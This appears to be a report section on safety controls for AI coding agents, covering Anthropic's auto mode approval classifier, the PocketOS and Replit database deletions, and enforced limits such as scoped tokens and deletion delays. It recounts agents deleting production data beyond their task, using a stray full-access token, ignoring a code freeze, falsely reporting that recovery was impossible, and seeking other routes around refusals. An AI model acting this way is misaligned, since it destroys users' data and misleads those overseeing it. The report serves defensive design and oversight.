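In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's commands. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read information skip this review. Almost everything else goes through a quick first check that tends to block too much. If that check blocks an action, the model reviews it again with longer reasoning before deciding.

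The second model receives what the user wrote and the commands the agent tries to run. The program hides the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one cannot influence the decision. If the second model blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it let through, so also asking a person would have raised the total to 943. People might read each request more carefully if they got fewer of them, but the experiment didn't test that.

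Auto mode did slightly worse on mistakes agents had made in real work. Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

We can put these figures into the rule. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands rejected (c) | Harmless commands rejected (m) | Worth having if a dangerous command's harm is at least |
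|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 13.6% | about 3% | 220 times a harmless one's benefit |
| Auto mode | 83% | 0.4% | 5 times a harmless one's benefit |

Deleting a company's database would easily exceed either threshold, so even a poor human check can be better than none. But these figures suggest the software is a much better filter than the human check. The comparison is rough because it combines different groups of people and commands. It also counts every rejected harmless command as a loss, although users may have rejected some because they were useless.

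Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

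In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A developer who actually reads every approval request would know what they had meant. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such developers.

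Claude Code's auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers use).

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI coding tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

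1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. To do that, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account.
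4. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Its backups were attached to the same volume and disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing newer bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

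Accounts of the incident differ on the date and the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to 27 April and reports significant data loss. But Crane writes that the deletion happened on Friday 24 April, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date.

The reports of lost data were accurate at first. Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had confirmed the recovery (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back. The three months of bookings were therefore recovered, and the lasting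 harm was a weekend of disruption and emergency work.

PocketOS could not have counted on that. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. But in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

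Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a single workspace or project, though Railway had not made the choice obvious. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, even one limited to the live environment could have deleted the database there. To prevent that, the token would also have had to be limited to certain types of operation.

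When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, may not describe what led to the command, because the model produced it afterwards. Anthropic had described the same pattern a month earlier, in an agent that met a login error and started searching files for other tokens. The company designed auto mode to block this, but auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, and PocketOS was using Cursor.

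### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

Nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders, along with its records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

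The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, and it worked, according to posts that LatestLY reproduces. Someone who believed the agent might have abandoned recoverable data. The false answer is also a good reason to be cautious about the explanation Crane received.

The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The app used the same database for development and live data, so nothing prevented the agent from changing live records while it worked on the code. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

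### Instructions are advice to the agent

In the earlier cases, a machine advised a person, who could ignore it. With an agent, the roles can be reversed, and the person gives instructions that the agent may not follow. The agent could ignore Lemkin's eleven warnings, just as a driver can ignore the chime in a speeding car. Crane makes the same point about the standing instructions that companies give their agents: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

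An enforced limit works regardless of what text the model produces. If the agent's token lacks permission to delete a database, the server refuses the agent's request to delete it. If the server requires someone to confirm by text message, the agent cannot confirm on their behalf unless it can also read their messages. In the report's terms, these limits are hard stops for the agent, although a person can still lift them.

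Developers often write instructions where they need enforced limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found 870 passages with security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of these rules matched a control already built into the program, depending on how strict the comparison was. A setting can enforce "never run this command", but no simple setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret. Both rules look the same in the file, so the developer gets no sign of which one the program will enforce.

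Yan counted any control that existed, whether or not developers had switched it on, so even fewer rules may have had an active control in practice. The files also came from search results, not a random sample.

Instructions are still useful. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about the limits of a task raised the share of actions outside those limits from 0% to 17.1%. Instructions are also the only way to express many preferences, such as keeping a solution simple. But an instruction that an agent follows 99% of the time is poor protection for a database, because a single violation could delete it.

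An enforced limit can also fail by covering too little. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted back to Crane prohibited destructive "git" commands, which change a project's version history. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so software that enforced the rule's exact words would have allowed it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. A limit on the server is therefore safer than a list of forbidden commands on the developer's computer, because every route to the data passes through the server.

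### Which limits would have worked, and at what cost

| Enforced limit | PocketOS | Replit | Cost in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token that can only manage domains | Would have blocked the deletion | No help, because the agent already had access to the database | Someone has to set up a token for each job |
| A live database that the agent cannot change | Would have blocked it, if the limit also covered stray tokens | Would have blocked it | Changes need a separate publishing step |
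| Confirmation by a person outside the agent's reach | Would have blocked it, unless the person approved without reading | The same | Automatic scripts have to wait for someone |
| A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion | Would have let PocketOS undo it | Rollback already did this job | Unwanted data stays for two days |
| A sandbox with no access to other files or the internet | Would have blocked it | No help, because the live database was part of the workspace | Someone has to configure each new tool |

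Replit chose the second limit. According to its current documentation, its agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot change the original. When a developer publishes a new version, Replit flags any change that could remove data, offers to test it on a copy, and waits for approval. The developer gives one approval before the production database changes instead of many small ones along the way, but can still lose data by approving without reading.

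Railway chose the delay. Its website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly by programs, including the PocketOS agent's, took effect at once. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that both kinds of deletion now have the same delay.

That inconveniences people who really want to delete something, but the inconvenience is minor compared with losing a production database. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asked Railway to remove an unwanted volume and learned that the 48-hour wait "cannot be shortened". In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a deleted volume still on the list, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. Clearer messages would solve much of this.

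A delay reduces H, the harm a wrong command does, because someone has two days to notice the mistake, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to send a wrong command. It works well for deleted data, because people tend to notice quickly when data is gone. It cannot undo an email that a customer has read or a secret that has appeared on a public website. Anthropic therefore designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

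Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions by agents using its models were irreversible. A task with 250 actions would then include about two, and a developer might read two approval requests more carefully than 250. However, the estimate relies on an AI model that judged each action on its own, and an action's label may not show whether anyone can undo it. For example, before May, the same Railway deletion could be undone if made through the website but not if made by a program.

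Preventing the September file deletion would have required a different limit. If the developer had made the original files read-only for the agent, following the pointers to delete them would have produced an error message, but the agent would then have needed another way to deliver finished work. A backup on another disk would have been simpler and would also have protected against many other mistakes.

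All these limits depend on someone setting them up correctly. In 2026, agents from several AI companies entered real outside systems during security tests, so a company should check that its limits work before relying on them.

### The case for letting agents act alone

Approving every step takes time. If a task needs 300 commands and a developer spends ten seconds reading each, review takes 50 minutes, and the developer can do little else between requests. A developer who runs several agents at once would have to review requests from all of them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code that agents write.

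Agents that stop less often for approval can get more done. Anthropic says that teams and businesses using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive before adopting it. More changes are also not always better. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

The low catch rate is a better argument for autonomy than the extra output. An approval prompt that stops about one dangerous command in seven gives little protection and may make people feel safer than they are. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Its experiment supports this for long runs of routine requests, but doesn't show that people would miss a rare, clearly worded question about deleting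 a live database.

Replacing users' review with one automated check also concentrates the risk, because a flaw in auto mode could let the same harmful command through for every user. Shared software concentrates risk in driverless cars in the same way. Limits on tokens and servers do not depend on the model behind the check, so they would still work if the check failed.

An agent that acts alone also needs a reliable record of its actions, since nobody watches each step. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, a developer may have to rely on the agent's own account of what happened, which was wrong in Lemkin's case.
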